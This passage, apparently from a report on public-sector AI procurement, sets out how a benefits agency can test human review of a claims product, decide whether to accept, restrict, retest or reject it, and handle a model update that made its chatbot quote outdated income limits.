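The human review file needs a test because a good product and a competent officer can still perform poorly together. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each of 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right on average, while those who saw chatbot suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate got about 76%.

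On questions that unaided caseworkers found easy, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also ignored some correct suggestions, and on the hardest questions they got only 65% right even when every suggestion they saw was correct. These caseworkers help people apply and do not decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, so officers with a full file may do better. The agency still cannot work out the combined error rate of the officers and the product from the product's score alone.

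Suppose the agency handles 3,000 eligible claimants a week, and the product wrongly recommends refusing 0.5% of them, or 15 people. If officers catch 90% of these errors, one or two people a week are wrongly refused benefits, compared with ten if officers catch only a third.

To measure this, the head of claims can plant 100 wrong refusals among 2,000 closed claims and spread them over several weeks. The errors have to be fairly rare, because officers who met one in every fifth file would become more alert than usual. The test should also count how often officers overrule correct recommendations to pay.

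The results may not last. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in which use tended to decline. Officers might also come to trust a product too much. The agency should therefore track each month how often officers open the reasons and how often they disagree.

### The decision rule

TAIRC gives four possible outcomes, which are to accept, constrain, retest or reject the system. It does not set thresholds for choosing between them, so the agency writes its own rule and applies it to each use separately:

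1. **Reject** the product if the use is on the banned list, if the test shows an error rate above the limit, or if the seller refuses access that a condition requires and the agency cannot get the evidence another way.
2. **Retest** if the evidence for any condition is missing, void or inconclusive. The agency may meanwhile use the product at any lower level it has passed.
3. **Restrict** the product if it meets every condition for a narrower task but not for the whole use.
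4. **Accept** it if every condition holds, and a qualified reviewer who did not rely on the sales presentation can reconstruct the decision from the file.

The last condition comes from TAIRC, which treats a package as incomplete if an important answer was only given in a meeting or promised for later. The Open Contracting Partnership likewise advises buyers to keep detailed records of their criteria, scores and decisions.

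At level 3, the product passes if it makes no more than one wrongful recommendation among 947 eligible claimants. Ten or more would be strong evidence that it exceeds the 0.5% limit, and a result between two and nine is inconclusive. Four, for example, would be a rate of 0.42%, which is below the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 1%. The seller should look for the cause, and the agency should then test again on new claims.

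The agency allows only one retest per version. A product with an error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests.

The agency needs similar care when it restricts the chatbot to certain topics. Suppose the chatbot gets 8 of 236 questions wrong at level 2, and 7 of those are about self-employed income. To exclude that topic, the agency should draw 236 new questions from the remaining topics. If the chatbot passes, the agency can accept it for those topics and send questions about self-employment to an officer. Rescoring the original test without that topic might leave 1 error in 200 questions, but that result only supports a failure rate under 2.35%, and the agency would have chosen the topic after seeing the results.

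At level 3, the agency might let the product recommend payment but never refusal. This would remove the most harmful recommendation, although the agency would still need a separate limit on wrong payments. Officers could also start to read a missing recommendation as a hint to refuse. To prevent this, the agency could withhold the recommendation from a random share of the claims the product would recommend paying, so that officers regularly see good claims without one.

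### A high certificate for an older version

Two sellers bid in December 2026. The larger one has a certificate at the highest assurance level of a respected scheme. An outside body tested version 4 of its product in January 2026, using claims from several benefits agencies. The seller is offering version 5, which runs on a newer model, and argues that a better model can only improve the results.

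The agency should not accept this argument. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.93% on the benefits questions, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.51%, and the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%. Some of each difference may be chance, and the gap could be narrower or wider in a finished product, but the scores still show that a newer release is not reliably better at this task.

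The agency checks each file in the certificate. As with the retailer's refund agent, the findings about staff access probably still apply, but the configuration record, error rates and attack tests are void for version 5. Even for version 4, the certificate would not satisfy item 5 at level 3, because the outside body tested other agencies' claims under other rules.

The agency could ask to buy version 4 instead. This would preserve more of the evidence, but only if the seller can keep that version running and fix its security flaws for the whole contract. If another company supplies the underlying model, that company may retire it before the contract ends. The agency would then face the same question a year later, with less time to answer it.

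Under the decision rule, the agency can accept version 5 for summaries once the product passes the 46-summary test and meets the other level 1 conditions, which might take two or three days. Levels 2 and 3 require a retest. The certificate saves some work on security but doesn't exempt the seller from the accuracy tests.

### Good tests and no certificate

The other bidder has six employees and no certificates. It reports one wrongful recommendation among 1,200 eligible claimants at a neighbouring agency, which supports a failure rate under 0.4%. The bidder ran that test itself, so the agency repeats it on 947 of its own eligible claimants. The product makes one wrongful recommendation and passes.

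The seller also meets the other conditions except item 10, because no outsider has examined its security. Requiring a certificate from every bidder would have excluded the seller before anyone saw these results. Waiving item 10 would be equally wrong, because the theft of claimants' bank details would do the same damage at a seller with six employees as at a much larger one.

ForHumanity tells buyers to consider adjustments for small and medium-sized bidders. The agency can adjust the form of proof, the deadline and the cost without changing the condition. For example, it could accept a focused examination by an independent security firm instead of a full certificate, and offer to pay for the examination. It would have to make the same offer to other bidders in the same position. The agency could also run the product on its own servers, so the examiner would have fewer systems to inspect.

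While it waits, the agency can accept the product at level 1, where a signed security statement is enough. If its rules allow a lighter security check for a service that holds no personal data, it can limit the chatbot to general questions and block claimants from entering personal details. The level 3 outcome is "retest", but the missing test is a security test, and the accuracy result still counts.

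A small seller might also go out of business. Rudzicz suggests escrow (a third party holds a copy of the software for the buyer) or an equivalent arrangement. The agency would still need someone who could run the copy, so it should try running it once before level 3 begins.

Each bidder now lacks one important piece of evidence. The larger seller has to show that version 5 makes few enough mistakes on the agency's claims, and the smaller one has to show that outsiders cannot break in. If both succeed, the agency compares price and quality as usual. If neither can finish before the deadline, the agency can buy for level 1 and leave refusals to its officers.

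### One update, from notice to rollback

Suppose the smaller seller passes its security examination and wins. The product goes into use at all three levels, with self-employment excluded from the chatbot's topics. On Monday 1 March 2027, the seller gives notice that it will move the product to a newer model on 31 March. Its change report, which Rudzicz also recommends, lists the new model and shorter standing instructions. The rules database and connections stay the same.

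This voids the files on configuration, performance, security tests and human review for the new version. They remain valid for the old version, which keeps running. The officers have a spare set of claims ready, because preparing one would take each of two officers about 15 working days, longer than the 14 days' notice they were given.

The agency has its results by 19 March. The new version makes no serious error in 46 summaries and gives one wrong answer in 236. At level 3, it wrongly recommends refusing 6 of 947 eligible claimants, compared with one for the old version. The new version also passes the other repeated checks for levels 1 and 2, so the agency accepts it for summaries and answers. The agency withholds consent for level 3, where the seller keeps the old version running while looking for the cause. The contract has to include a price for running two versions, or the seller may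 send the agency a large bill at this point.

The summaries and the chatbot move to the new model on 31 March. New income limits take effect the next day, and the officers update the rules database. Because a new rule voids the performance file, they ask the chatbot 50 questions about the new limits, and it answers all of them correctly.

On 9 April, officers check their weekly sample of 200 live answers and find 11 wrong instead of the usual two or three. Nearly all the wrong answers quote last year's income limit. Each of the 50 test questions named the year, but claimants rarely do. When a question doesn't name a year, the new model uses a figure from its training data and ignores the database. The 236-question test in March could not reveal this because the figure in the training data still matched the one in the database.

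The agency switches off the chatbot that afternoon and sends questions to officers. The seller then has to roll back to the "Last Known Good", ForHumanity's term for an earlier state known to work. Restoring everything as it was on 30 March would also restore last year's income limits, so the agency asks for the old model and instructions with the new database. This combination has been making recommendations at level 3 since 1 April without trouble, but nobody has tested it on claimants' questions.

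Before reopening the chatbot on Monday 12 April, officers ask it the 11 questions it failed and 49 similar ones, none of which includes a year. All 60 answers are correct. A test this small cannot show that the error rate is below 2%, so the officers double the weekly sample to 400 answers and run a new 236-question test that week.

The agency also has to find the people who received wrong answers. The chatbot answered about 4,000 questions between 1 and 9 April, and if the sample was typical, about 220 of the answers were wrong. Officers search the logs for conversations that quoted the old limit and write to everyone in them who left contact details. Some people asked anonymously and may have decided not to apply. For them, the agency posts a correction on the chatbot's opening page and accepts late applications as if they had arrived on the day of the conversation.
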